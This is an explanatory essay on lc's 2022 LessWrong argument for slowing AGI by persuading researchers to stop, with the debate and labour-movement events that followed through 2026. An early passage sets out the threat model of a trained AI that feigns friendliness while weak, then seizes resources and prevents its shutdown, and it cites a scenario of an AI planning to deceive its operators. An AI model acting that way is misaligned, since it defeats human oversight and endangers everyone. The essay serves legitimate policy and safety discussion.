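# lc's "What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like": the 2022 case for persuading AI researchers to stop, and what followed

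## What lc argued in April 2022

The pseudonymous user lc published "What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like", an essay about slowing AI development, on the web forum LessWrong on 5 April 2022. lc argues that people who expect advanced AI to kill everyone, and who see little hope of making it safe in time, should try to delay it, starting by talking to the researchers who build it. lc uses "containment" to mean delay, as when a state tries to hold back a rival's nuclear programme. Other writers on AI often use the word to mean locking a system inside a secure computer.

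### LessWrong and "Death With Dignity"

LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009, is a community blog and forum about reasoning, decision-making and AI. He also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit that does alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their makers or humanity intend. His essays had given many LessWrong users a specific fear about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work.

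Developers do not write a modern AI system's aims line by line. They train a large network by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, and nobody can reliably read the system's aims off those numbers afterwards. The fear is that training that rewards the appearance of friendliness may therefore produce a system that behaves well only while it is weak. If such a system came to outstrip people, the argument goes, it would have reason to take control of resources and prevent anyone from switching it off, and humanity would get no second attempt. *The Alignment Problem* (2022), a LessWrong summary of Yudkowsky's views, states that humanity cannot coordinate well enough to simply decline to build such a system.

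Yudkowsky was much gloomier than most people in the field. In *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021), a poll of people working on long-term AI risk, the median answers to the two questions about the likelihood of an existential catastrophe were 20% and 30%. The five MIRI researchers who replied answered the second question with 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

Yudkowsky published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on 1 April 2022, four days before lc's essay. The post plays on April Fool's Day, but a MIRI colleague explained in a comment, which Yudkowsky endorsed, that only the title and the closing exchange about the joke were not serious. Yudkowsky said that humanity would not solve alignment or even try very hard. In one scenario, a researcher finds signs that a system may be planning to deceive its operators, but the managers continue because the signs are uncertain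 and competitors are close behind.

Yudkowsky advised people to stop counting on survival and work for "dignity", which the post defines as humanity's log odds of surviving. The log odds are log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the chance of survival. On that scale, raising the chance from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about as much dignity as raising it from one in three to one in two, so a pessimist still has something to work for.

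Delay counts on this scale only if it changes the final odds. Yudkowsky remarks that if DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) and Anthropic (a rival) both backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. lc would want that extra year. The title of lc's essay and its complaint about people who would sooner lie down and die than act read very much like a reply to "Death With Dignity", though the essay never names it.

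### The argument for delay

lc does not number any premises. Put in order, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. AGI would probably be a catastrophe, whoever built it.
2. Alignment research is unlikely to succeed before AGI arrives.
3. Every period of delay is worth having, even if the catastrophe comes in the end.
4. Progress towards AGI depends on particular people, and others can reach those people and talk to them.
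5. So anyone who accepts all this should be working on delay, and the more pessimistic they are, the more of their time they should give to it.

lc assumes that readers already accept the claims about catastrophe and failed alignment, and does not defend them. Instead, lc accuses these readers of inconsistency for holding such beliefs without trying to persuade AI researchers to stop. A reader who puts the risk at 20% can dismiss much of this argument, but it is much more awkward for one who agrees with Yudkowsky.

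Nor does lc ask anyone to give up on alignment. Outreach is to run alongside it. What lc objects to is treating alignment as the whole job, when the underlying goal is to prevent or postpone the disaster and a mathematical theory of safe agents is only one means to that. lc reports learning informally that the alternative was "quasi-taboo" among people who had devoted their lives to the problem. (Early commenters quote a version with plain "taboo", a word that readers disputed at once, and at least one other sentence now opens differently, so lc evidently edited the text after publication.)

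The argument depends most on the claim about reachable people, which gets the least support. In the essay, lc says only that there seems to be no good reason to think nuclear weapons take more genius to develop than AGI does, and that persuading nuclear scientists to stop has had some success. In the comments, lc argues more fully that a handful of organisations were driving the field forward, and that the big gains of the previous decade had come more from their research and willingness to spend than from faster chips. Those laboratories also published their insights freely, in lc's view for status and intellectual pleasure rather than money, and people can change habits like that.

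lc also accepted a limit. Once it became common knowledge that one to ten billion dollars would buy AGI, delaying tactics would probably stop working, since the leading laboratories would have no secrets left to withhold. If computing power were the only remaining constraint, lc wrote, "we're doomed." So the strategy rests on a factual bet about 2022: that important ideas were still missing, and that a few identifiable people were likely to find them.

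### Israel and Iran

The essay opens with Israel's response to the Iranian nuclear programme. Israel has judged ("however accurately", lc adds) that if Iran had nuclear weapons, it might well use them against Israel. Israel has built missile defences such as Iron Dome, but it is small and its planners do not trust those defences to be enough, so it also works to slow the programme down. It gets allies to impose sanctions, sabotages facilities and tries to induce nuclear researchers to defect.

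In this comparison, missile defence represents alignment research, and the campaign against Iran's nuclear programme represents what lc thinks is missing. lc then imagines telling an Israeli strategist that the campaign is pointless because Iran will get the bomb eventually. The strategist replies that Iran is not guaranteed to succeed, and that if it does, the people now living in Israel may already have died. Even if the bomb were coming tomorrow, the strategist adds, each day without it is another day of life for everyone it would have killed.

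lc allows that pressure could backfire by hardening Iran's resolve. But Iran is already pursuing the weapon, and lc's rule of thumb is that discouraging people from doing something generally results in less of it. This reply is thin because it presumes how people respond to pressure, and whether a given group of scientists would respond that way is an empirical matter.

The analogy works best as a point about attitude. A government that truly doubted its defences would not just rely on them, and lc thinks the same should go for people who doubt alignment research. The analogy gives much less support to the idea that AI can be delayed by nonviolent persuasion, which is all lc proposes. Israel has a state's resources and uses coercion, and of the methods on lc's list, only the appeal to individual researchers carries over to AI. That appeal ought to be easier to make in AI in one respect, because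 a persuader can invoke self-interest. On lc's premises, an AI researcher who succeeds dies with everybody else, whereas an Iranian physicist has no reason to expect the bomb to kill its makers.

### What a day of delay is worth

lc puts no figure on a day. A rough one is easy to supply, though the arithmetic that follows is not lc's. About 8.2 billion people are alive. One more day for each of them is 8.2 billion person-days, or roughly 22 million person-years. Multiply by the probability that AGI would have killed everyone on arrival: at 95% a day's delay is worth about 21 million person-years, and at 30% a little under 7 million.

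Delay also does harm if AI would have gone well. About 170,000 people die each day. If a benign AGI could prevent all those deaths and give each person 40 more years, a day's delay would lose 6.8 million person-years, multiplied by the probability of the good outcome. The expected gain and loss from delay then balance when the chance of catastrophe is about 23%. If each person would instead live 1,000 more years, they balance at about 88%. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 95% favours delay on either assumption, while someone at 30% favours it on the first and opposes it on the second. So lc is right that pessimists should care most about delay, but the argument does not hold for moderates who hope for a great deal from AI.

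Both sums leave out future generations. They also leave out the chance that the extra time would let alignment researchers succeed, which could easily outweigh everything else in the calculation.

Numbers this large are also a reason to be nervous. For the reader at 95%, an hour's conversation with a one-in-a-million chance of delaying AGI by a day gains about 21 person-years in expectation. A clumsy conversation with the same chance of hastening AGI by a day loses as many. A pessimist can learn from the arithmetic that delay is very valuable, but not which conversations would bring it about.

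### The conversation at EleutherAI

lc had tried one such conversation and described it so that critics would have a real case to attack instead of an imagined one. The target was EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective. According to EleutherAI's own history, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded it in July 2020 as a server on the chat platform Discord, for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open. GPT-3 was the large language model that OpenAI had announced that year and kept under its own control. Most of the early members, as *EleutherAI* (2022) recounts, were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. By early 2022 they had released GPT-NeoX-20B, for a time the largest open-source language model in the world.

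lc considered the group's conduct before 2022 probably more damaging than OpenAI's, and was surprised to find that most of those involved knew the arguments about AGI risk and agreed with them. Their server even had a channel for alignment. lc went into it and told them, in effect, that they seemed to be hastening everyone's death, with a link to one of their blog posts as evidence.

The post was EleutherAI's *rotary embeddings* (2021), which Gao wrote with seven co-authors. It concerns a detail of the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. A transformer compares the words in a text pair by pair, and it needs information about each word's position. The rotary method represents each word as a set of arrows and rotates them by an angle proportional to the word's position, which is *m*θ at position *m* and *n*θ at position *n*. The comparison depends on the angle between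 two arrows, and the rotations change that angle by (*m* − *n*)θ. The comparison therefore reflects how far apart two words are, wherever they appear in the text.

In EleutherAI's tests on models with about 1.4 billion parameters, training converged roughly 30% faster than with learned absolute positions, a standard method, and 10 to 20% faster than with a stronger alternative. Running the model took 1 to 3% more compute. This is a very pure form of capabilities research, work that makes AI systems more powerful. But Jianlin Su had already published the method, and it had a following among Chinese language researchers. EleutherAI said it wrote the blog post to bring the method to the attention of the wider academic community.

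The members answered lc with a standard post, probably EleutherAI's *why release a large language model*, which defends the group's plan to publish a copy of GPT-3. The post argues that safety researchers need large models to study, that models of GPT-3's size are evidently not world-ending, and that more than 99% of the harm was done when OpenAI's paper showed such a model was possible. Well-funded groups were already building their own. lc replied that the standard post made no sense and argued for keeping the world alive a little longer.

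If that was the post, lc chose a good target. Someone who copies a known model can fairly argue that everyone already has the technology, but that argument is a poor defence of advertising a training improvement that many Western researchers had not yet noticed.

lc then argued politely with Gao and a few others for about an hour. By the end, lc writes, some members had admitted, seemingly sincerely, that the rotary embeddings post was bad. Some also confessed to a perhaps unhealthy interest in publishing "cool stuff", no matter how dangerous.

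lc had "no idea" whether this did any good, but had a hunch that it did, because EleutherAI began trying to use its models for alignment research soon afterwards. That is weak evidence, as lc partly concedes, because EleutherAI had already alluded to such plans in its standard post. The account is also lc's alone, and the people in it were about as receptive as any AI developers could be, since they already shared the fear. lc agreed in the comments that bluntness had worked for this reason, and that OpenAI and DeepMind would need a different approach.

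### The institution lc asked for

lc wanted an organisation to take over from there. It could talk to the same people more than once, and employ staff to judge whether a group's research was really bringing AGI closer. It could help researchers who had no idea what else to do with their skills to find other careers. And it could run A/B tests, trying different approaches on different people and comparing the results. lc does not say what the testers would count as a result. They would also have trouble keeping their groups apart, since researchers in the same laboratory talk to each other.

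lc proposed focusing outreach on people already at DeepMind or OpenAI. The worry was that warning the whole field of machine learning about AGI might tempt people to leave harmless specialities for the dangerous work of building it. lc thought this worry overblown, but the narrower outreach avoids it altogether.

In the comments, lc hoped that people doing genuine alignment work at DeepMind would stay, and suggested that a researcher who became worried but did not resign could still push the company towards alignment research and internal safeguards. lc did not offer to found the organisation, citing a lack of "gumption", but begged some reader to do it and promised spare time to whoever did.

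## The objections on LessWrong and the result of the 2022 Review

lc's post had drawn 138 comments by April 2025, and few of the main objections were to delay itself. Readers argued more about method. Several thought that a bad approach to AI researchers would leave those researchers less willing to listen than before.

### How outreach could backfire

The top comment came from Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety. Byrnes imagined someone accusing a capabilities researcher of hastening the apocalypse. The researcher tells the accuser to get lost, and when someone else later brings a better argument, dismisses it as the same stupid one they have already heard. If Byrnes is right, each failed approach in the A/B tests that lc wanted could make a researcher less receptive to later ones.

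He also thought that a movement built on sabotaging enemies would attract the wrong people. lc had proposed only conversation, but the post opens with the example of a state that sabotages nuclear facilities, and another commenter asked that nobody physically harm AI researchers.

Byrnes accepted the goal, writing that with a magic wand he might well stop the top AGI researchers, at least until safety work had advanced. In practice, he preferred good teaching, gentle argument when the subject came up, and research that might lead to a more rigorous case that AGI is dangerous. He pointed out that some reasonable people had followed all the arguments and still put the chance of doom below 10%.

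Another commenter warned that lc's opening line to EleutherAI would be badly received at DeepMind. lc accepted this, but another reply suggested that people only get very angry at a strange idea if they suspect it is true, so perhaps DeepMind was already partly persuaded. This is a poor answer, because if the organisation lc wanted counted both agreement and anger as progress, it could never learn that it was doing harm.

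lc's comparison with Iran ran into similar trouble. One reader cited the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, whose game-theoretic models predict that sanctions destroy the domestic opposition to an Iranian bomb. A model's forecast is not an observation, but it does contradict lc's rule of thumb in the very case lc chose.

A commenter who had grown up among advocates of cryonics (freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them later) offered it as a precedent. Dozens of brilliant and passionate people had argued for cryonics, the commenter said, but the public came to think it even weirder, and the advocates blamed other people's stupidity. The commenter thought they cared more about being right in a hopeless cause than about getting what they wanted, and advised activists to sort out their own motives first. That may be good advice, but it is hard to generalise from cryonics, which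 asks people to pay for a procedure that has never revived anyone and might have stayed unpopular however its advocates behaved.

A commenter also worried that activism could damage credibility with governments. Much of the existing outreach on AI risk went to officials, the commenter explained, partly so that the people doing it would be the designated experts when something went visibly wrong. Governments in a crisis will accept drastic advice, as they did with Covid lockdowns, but perhaps not from people they remember as troublemakers. The commenter was not sure this was true. The objection applies more to grassroots campaigning than to the private conversations lc had in mind. It also depends on a warning shot, a harmful but survivable AI incident that changes opinion in time. Anyone who doubts that one will come early enough has less reason to protect their credibility for it.

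One commenter disputed lc's claim that outreach limited to DeepMind and OpenAI could not tempt anyone into more dangerous work, arguing that how much researchers speed up AGI depends on how they choose what to work on. Someone who tweaks known algorithms for a better benchmark score does less to bring AGI closer than someone hunting for new algorithms, and someone deliberately trying to build AGI does the most. Convincing any of them that AGI is deadly, the commenter said, requires arguing that undiscovered algorithms could bring large jumps in ability across many fields. The listener may remember that part and go looking for those algorithms.

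The same commenter feared that outreach workers would end up repeating a doctrine, and that researchers would then rightly see them as fighters in an ideological struggle, with no coherent views of their own, and stop taking their arguments seriously. The commenter still wanted people to work on the strategy, as long as they noticed its drawbacks.

### Whether the subject was taboo

lc's remark that this sort of thinking was taboo set off a separate dispute. One commenter flatly denied it, having discussed the idea with various people on and off for five years. Others recognised the feeling. One likened it to the moment, very early in the Covid pandemic, when a shop clerk asked why they were buying so many canned goods. Another described an unwritten rule against alienating powerful groups in effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that funds much of the work on AI risk, and gave Byrnes's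 comment as an example of people enforcing it. Yet another felt no inhibition at all and had just been surprised that so few people brought the idea up.

lc withdrew the word, explaining that the idea had met with "a lot of weird resistance". Both sides may have been right. People can discuss something privately for five years and still hesitate to post about it, and lc knew of no earlier LessWrong post on the subject. One reader noticed that most commenters seemed to agree with lc, and wondered whether the consensus against the idea had ever been real.

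The commenter who denied the taboo had argued against the idea for years, comparing AGI to fossil fuels. Governments struggle to limit emissions even though climate scientists nearly all agree about the harm. The commenter thought the situation with AGI was like one in which climatology did not exist and the only acknowledged experts on the long-term effects of fossil fuels were petroleum engineers and executives. In the commenter's view, the best remedy was to convince people inside the industry, which meant not antagonising them, and so not calling for bans yet.

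This person changed their mind for two reasons. Their median forecast for AGI had moved from about 2040 to about 2030, which left much less time for polite persuasion. They had also stopped relying on their assumption that slowing AI would get easier as AGI approached and warning shots alarmed people.

Even then, the commenter wanted the work done by a well-coordinated group after a lot of planning, not by lone individuals. When many people can each act without the others' consent, whoever most overrates the plan is likely to go first. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The same criticism applies to lc's solo visit to EleutherAI.

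### Scott Alexander on the alliance with the labs

Scott Alexander, whose blog Astral Codex Ten shares many readers with LessWrong, also used the oil business as a comparison. His August 2022 essay "Why Not Slow AI Progress?" opens under the heading *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, where he imagines Exxon and Greenpeace as two wings of one happy community whose members all go to the same parties. Alexander wrote that AI safety really did work like this, and cited lc's post as an example of people in the movement asking why.

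Part of his explanation is historical. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, had written a doctoral thesis on superintelligence and was an early proponent of AI safety. OpenAI presented itself at its founding as a protection against dangerous AI, and safety researchers who left it then founded Anthropic. Some of the people who took the danger most seriously built the leading laboratories, which is better evidence than anything in lc's comment section for the claim that warnings about AGI also advertise it.

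Alexander mainly argued that a campaign to shame AI companies would do the most harm to the ones capable of shame, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, or their worried employees quit, the lead would pass to companies such as Facebook that cared less about safety. He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to build it in 2044. If American regulation held back both, China might get there in 2048. He said he had made these years up, and that the real gap might be thirty years, long enough to transform alignment research.

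A breach would also lose the safety movement the companies' support. They funded safety teams and let them study the newest models. One group was trying to get them to agree on a common policy for publishing dangerous results, and they were listening. Most researchers elsewhere were neutral or friendly towards safety work, but Alexander thought open hostility might lead them to see the safety movement as Texas oilmen see environmentalists. He judged the case for turning on the companies "pretty slim".

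Alexander's argument depends on how much safer a careful company's AGI would be. He expected OpenAI to try whatever half-baked alignment methods existed by then. Anyone who thinks these methods have a fair chance of working should want OpenAI to stay ahead. On lc's premises, the methods would fail whoever used them, so four more years of life would be a clear gain. Alexander was thinking mainly of public hostility and regulation, but his point about employees who quit also applies to lc's plan.

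### Katja Grace's reply

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, answered Alexander and Byrnes that December in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She agreed with lc that there seemed to be a quasi-taboo, and suspected that the phrase "slow down AI" made people think of terrorism. She meant more ordinary measures, such as getting labs to agree on when to pause, getting journals to publish less, or organising the researchers who already feared their own work.

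She also didn't think restraint was radical. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, even though the disease killed 500,000 people a year. Geneticists agreed to a moratorium on some early experiments with recombinant DNA. Hardly anyone pursues human cloning, though it might give a country an advantage.

Grace quoted Byrnes's prediction that trying to slow AI through regulation would make researchers see safety advocates as "their enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". She thought such worries treated pressing for caution as the betrayal of a friendship, and she disagreed. She argued that researchers presumably do not want to destroy the world, that many share the fear, and that none has a moral right to endanger everyone else. If researchers might retaliate, she wrote, people should say "we might get punished" instead of calling the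 campaign a defection. She added that people outside the AI safety community, who have no such friendship to betray, could also press for delay.

That answers the moral charge but not Byrnes's forecast, because researchers can resent a campaign that is in their own interest. Grace allowed that the people in control of AI might react badly. Her evidence that people are persuadable was mixed. In a survey of machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave AI a 5 to 10% chance of destroying humanity, which suggests that many would at least listen to the argument. She also had no trouble discussing the risk with Uber drivers and her therapist, but this is weaker evidence because they had no AI careers to lose.

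She was on firmer ground against the claim that a slower lab merely loses a race. She compared three simple games in which two players each decide whether to build. Building costs 1 unit. In an ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone also takes the other's 10 units. In what she called a suicide race, any building destroys everything, and both players lose 10. The third game gives building a 50% chance of that disaster, and otherwise follows the arms race. Her rules produce these payoffs for one player:

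| | Arms race | Suicide race | 50% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| This player alone builds | +9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only the other builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |

Whatever the other player does, building is the better choice in the arms race and the worse one in the suicide race. In the third game, each player should copy the other, so two cautious players can both refrain from building if each trusts the other to do the same.

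Grace did not calculate the thresholds between the kinds of game, but they follow from her payoffs. If *p* is the chance of disaster, building alone has an expected payoff of 9 − 20*p*, which is better than staying out when *p* is below 45%. If the other player is building, joining in has an expected payoff of −1 − 10*p*, which is better than the −10 for staying out when *p* is below 90%. So a player who puts the risk at 30% should build, one at 60% should do whatever the other player does, and one at 95% should never build. Grace stressed that she had invented the payoffs, so these percentages don't apply to real laboratories. They do show why someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky can't justify racing on the grounds that a rival is doing so.

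A low risk does not automatically justify racing either. In a more elaborate model, Grace let the players divide their effort between safety and capabilities. She gave unaligned AGI only a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future, and assumed the rival spent nothing on safety. The best choice was still to put everything into safety and give up any chance of winning, because the rival would get half the benefit of that work and build a safer system.

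### The 2022 Review

LessWrong users in effect judged both posts a year later, in the site's annual review. Each winter the site asks them to vote on which posts at least a year old have proved valuable. The review is meant to correct for fads and for karma, the running score that readers' weighted votes give a post. *The LessWrong 2022 Review*, the December 2023 announcement, limited voting to people with accounts from before January 2022. To reach the final vote, a post needed two preliminary votes by 17 December and then at least one written review by 14 January. The final vote ran for two more weeks.

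A vote of 1 meant that a post was good, 4 that it was quite important, and 9 that it was a crucial piece of intellectual progress. These votes used 1, 10 and 45 of a voter's 500 points, so a voter could cast at most eleven votes of 9. If anyone used more than 500 points, the system scaled down all their votes.

LessWrong users published 5,330 posts in 2022. According to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, 579 received a preliminary vote, 363 qualified for review and 168 reached the final ballot, where 333 people cast 5,007 votes. lc's post came 29th, though it is numbered 28 because the list starts at 0. That put it among the top 50, which the site features.

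lc's post did better on karma than in the Review. In a copy of the site from April 2025, it had 679 points, the third-highest total for any post from 2022. Grace's essay had 551 points and came 4th in the Review, while "Death With Dignity" had 354 and came 2nd.

LessWrong counts two formal reviews of lc's post. One reviewer calls it "blindingly obvious" but says that it lay outside accepted discussion for too long, and gave it a 4, partly because it came before Yudkowsky's TIME article on the subject. The other review is almost certainly a short comment by someone who was surprised that a post with nearly 650 karma had no review yet and thought it should have one so that people could vote on it. If so, lc's post reached the ballot on a review that didn't discuss its argument. One review of Grace's essay was also written for this purpose, and its reviewer called it trivial.

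A deeper criticism came in what looks like an ordinary comment. The commenter accepted that lc's conclusion made sense if AGI would be either wonderful or terrible, and much more likely terrible, but expected a bell curve, with most of the probability on futures somewhere in the middle. The commenter also thought that improving the world now would probably help alignment too. Someone with that view can reject lc's strategy without contradicting themselves. lc had told another reader that alignment researchers agreed AGI would almost certainly be a disaster if built immediately. A third user replied that this was untrue and linked to a survey. The 2021 poll of people working on AI risk also suggests that lc overstated the agreement, although it did not ask about AGI built immediately.

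The votes show that a few hundred established users thought the post had lasting value. They are poor evidence that outreach works, or even that the voters believed it would. The reviewer who gave it a 4 praised it for saying something early and did not mention any result. The gap in the ranking between lc's post and Grace's is just as hard to interpret, because voters' reasons weren't recorded there. They may have preferred an essay that answered objections at length.

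There is better evidence that Grace's essay changed people's minds. One of its reviewers guessed that it had been very influential, and remembered a large shift towards slowing AI around when it appeared. The same reviewer complained that much of the later advocacy relied on arguments, such as those about lost jobs or copyright, that would also count against a lot of harmless technology. *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the essay "seminal" and says that support for slowing AI has grown a lot since. But some of this change may be due to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released three weeks before Grace published and which was showing millions of people how fast AI was moving.

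## Can researchers be persuaded to stop, and would it slow AI?

Outreach could persuade every researcher it reached to stop and still fail to delay AGI, if other people soon did the same work. Several of lc's readers raised versions of this replaceability objection.

### Scarce people and plentiful rivals

One critic argued that Iran has a limited number of nuclear engineers and centrifuges, whereas AI development is a "robust, agent-agnostic process". If DeepMind and OpenAI closed, the critic said, other labs would hire their staff, and if those people also gave up, researchers in neighbouring fields would retrain. Another reader pointed out that Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Tencent, the Russian bank Sberbank, the US National Security Agency and thousands of startups were also developing AI. This reader expected that building a dangerous system would continue to take less computing power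 and knowledge over time.

lc replied that none of these supplies is unlimited, and that talented people are the scarcest. Very few could do such research at a high level, which was why, in lc's opinion, second-tier labs were already an order of magnitude less effective than DeepMind. lc doubted that the atomic bomb would have arrived on the same date without Oppenheimer or von Neumann. lc also denied that market demand was driving the work. Published papers earned shareholders almost nothing, and executives paid for them out of an enthusiasm that often waned, so a wave of resignations on ethical grounds might put them off.

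The claim about demand has become less plausible. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that by July 2026 the AI buildout was the most expensive infrastructure bet in history, and that roughly 40% of the stock market depended on the story investors told about AI. An executive who loses the will to continue now has to explain that to investors.

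lc was on firmer ground about talent. In June 2025 Meta hired four OpenAI researchers for its superintelligence team, as Gurman and Wagner (2025) reported in *Meta taps four OpenAI researchers for Superintelligence team*, and companies don't poach people they can easily replace. But OpenAI carried on without the four, and Meta gained whatever they knew. lc had seen this problem and wanted people to leave AGI work altogether, not to change employers.

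As AI does more of the research, less is lost when a researcher resigns, but the critic's list of replacements did not include AI. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. By September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

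### lc's limit

lc had already conceded that delaying tactics would probably fail once few secrets remained, once computing power was the only constraint, or once it was common knowledge that $1 billion to $10 billion would buy AGI. It would be just as bad, lc thought, if everyone came to know which line of research led there.

Money on that scale is hardly an obstacle when AI is the most expensive infrastructure bet in history, and every lab has competitors. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025), part of the nonprofit's comparison of AI companies, covers eight developers, three of them Chinese.

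Nobody has established that AGI would cost $10 billion, and people still disagree about what would count as AGI. But in September 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI's leaders and the chief executive of chipmaker Nvidia were openly talking about its arrival. The industry plainly believes that enough money will buy AGI, and that belief is what mattered to lc's argument.

AI companies still have secrets, but these don't protect a lead for long. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Companies that are behind can also use distillation, which means training a model on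 a stronger one's outputs. This copies some of the stronger model's ability even if its makers' methods stay secret. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Amodei has called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

lc had hoped to persuade labs to publish less. OpenAI has in fact kept the design of its main models to itself since GPT-4 in 2023, citing competition as well as safety, and its rivals have stayed close anyway. They might have been closer still if it had published everything. Even so, the part of lc's plan that relied on withholding ideas looks much weaker than it did in 2022.

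Computing power is easier to control than ideas, which anyone can copy, because companies have to buy, house and power chips, and governments can count them. lc was therefore too quick to treat a race limited by computing power as already lost on the grounds that computing power is something "we can't really control". Amodei wants the United States to maintain export controls against China, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, favours caps on how much computing power companies may use for AI research. The power to restrict scarce chips lies mostly with governments, but researchers could help by asking them to use it.

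### EleutherAI and Leo Gao after 2022

lc's one reported success was with people who already feared AGI, and most capabilities researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI, a commenter pointed out, did not. Nor is it clear that it was a success. EleutherAI did do more safety-related work afterwards: in 2023 it became a nonprofit institute and released Pythia, a family of language models with snapshots from throughout training, which let researchers study how a model's abilities develop. But the group had mentioned such plans before lc turned up.

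Any regret about the rotary embeddings post also came too late to matter. Google used the method in PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model announced the day before lc's essay, and Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models later used it too. EleutherAI's post may have contributed little to this, since Jianlin Su had already published the method. Still, the case shows that outreach has to reach researchers before a technique spreads to competing labs, because they can't withdraw it afterwards.

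Leo Gao, with whom lc argued that day, now works at OpenAI, the company whose model EleutherAI had set out to copy. In a LessWrong discussion in 2025, Gao called it "really bad" to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) before anyone knows how to stop it killing everyone. An OpenAI colleague replied that he opposed a pause but supported Gao's speaking up. In July 2026 Gao warned of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI builds ever better AI, and wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". lc can't take credit for this, because Gao knew the arguments before they met. But Gao is a good example of what lc considered a useful second-best outcome, in which a worried researcher keeps the job and pushes for change from inside.

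### Leaving, or staying and speaking

A reader asked lc what would happen if outreach persuaded only the researchers who already took alignment a little seriously, leaving the least concerned people to build AGI, perhaps at Meta. lc compared keeping the more concerned researchers in their jobs to keeping Iranian physicists in their posts to restrain more radical colleagues. lc added that it was probably naive to expect much restraint from researchers whose names were on DeepMind's announcements of more capable agents.

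Many safety researchers have since left OpenAI, often for other AI labs. Jan Leike, who helped lead its alignment research, resigned in 2024, complaining that safety had taken a back seat to products, and joined Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, left the same year and now runs the lab Safe Superintelligence, as Notebookcheck mentions. These moves support the critics' point that a rival may gain a researcher when a cautious one resigns.

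Steven Adler, whose exit from OpenAI became public in January 2025, called the race to AGI a risky gamble. Fortune (2025) described his departure as part of an exodus of safety researchers. That week Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would bring forward some releases in response to an impressive model from DeepSeek. No one can show that the resignations changed OpenAI's timetable as DeepSeek's model did.

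In the 2024 "right to warn" letter, 13 people, most of whom had worked at OpenAI, asked AI companies to let staff speak more freely about risks. They wanted companies to drop non-disparagement agreements, set up anonymous reporting channels, and promise not to retaliate against whistleblowers, but they did not ask anyone to stop building AI. Six of the 13 signed anonymously.

By 2025 LessWrong users were arguing over whether safety researchers should publicly call for a halt. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind preferred internal memos and company chat channels. He thought employees who kept denouncing the industry on podcasts would probably lose permission to give interviews, and senior managers might see safety staff as radical troublemakers. He also didn't think a mass resignation of alignment researchers would be catastrophic for the companies' public case, because much ordinary product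 work involves getting models to do what users want, and companies could easily present that to policymakers as alignment.

An advocate of a global ban replied that a dozen respected people at one lab could change what their colleagues felt able to say. Someone who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind agreed, recalling that they had been afraid to speak publicly while at OpenAI, even when they didn't much care about keeping the job.

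Fear does not explain every employee's silence, however. One OpenAI employee thought dangerous superintelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity, but that it had only a tiny chance of killing or disempowering people in the next few decades. The employee felt good about speeding up capabilities and opposed a pause, arguing that it would deprive people of AI's benefits, break promises, and let computing power accumulate for use as soon as the pause ended. This person already knew about the danger, so lc's outreach workers would have had to persuade them that it was more likely in the next few decades than they thought.

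### The staff letter of July 2026

The DeepMind researcher had said he would be "pretty shocked" if 50 lab employees publicly called for everyone, including themselves, to stop. At first his expectation held. The October 2025 superintelligence statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public supported building it. The Future of Life Institute counted six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI among the signatories, but did not name them.

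A milder request drew far more support. In *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI research. The total soon reached 1,324, the figure Willison gives. The signatories wanted the option of slowing down later but did not promise to stop anything themselves, so the forecast about 50 employees may still be right.

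The letter's origins are more encouraging for lc. Notebookcheck reported that two nonprofits, Encode AI and Guidelight AI Standards, organised it. Adler co-founded Guidelight after leaving OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). Adler thus helped to organise a thousand researchers who had not quit, which is closer to the institution lc wanted than anything lc did alone. Adler may also have had more influence from outside, which complicates the worry about cautious people leaving.

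OpenAI still had worried staff, too. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list, also titled *Pacing the Frontier*, when it had 1,134 names, including 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. These are raw counts from companies of very different sizes, but they fit the fear that concern is concentrated in a few labs. However, Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also signed. He is one of the four researchers Meta had hired from OpenAI.

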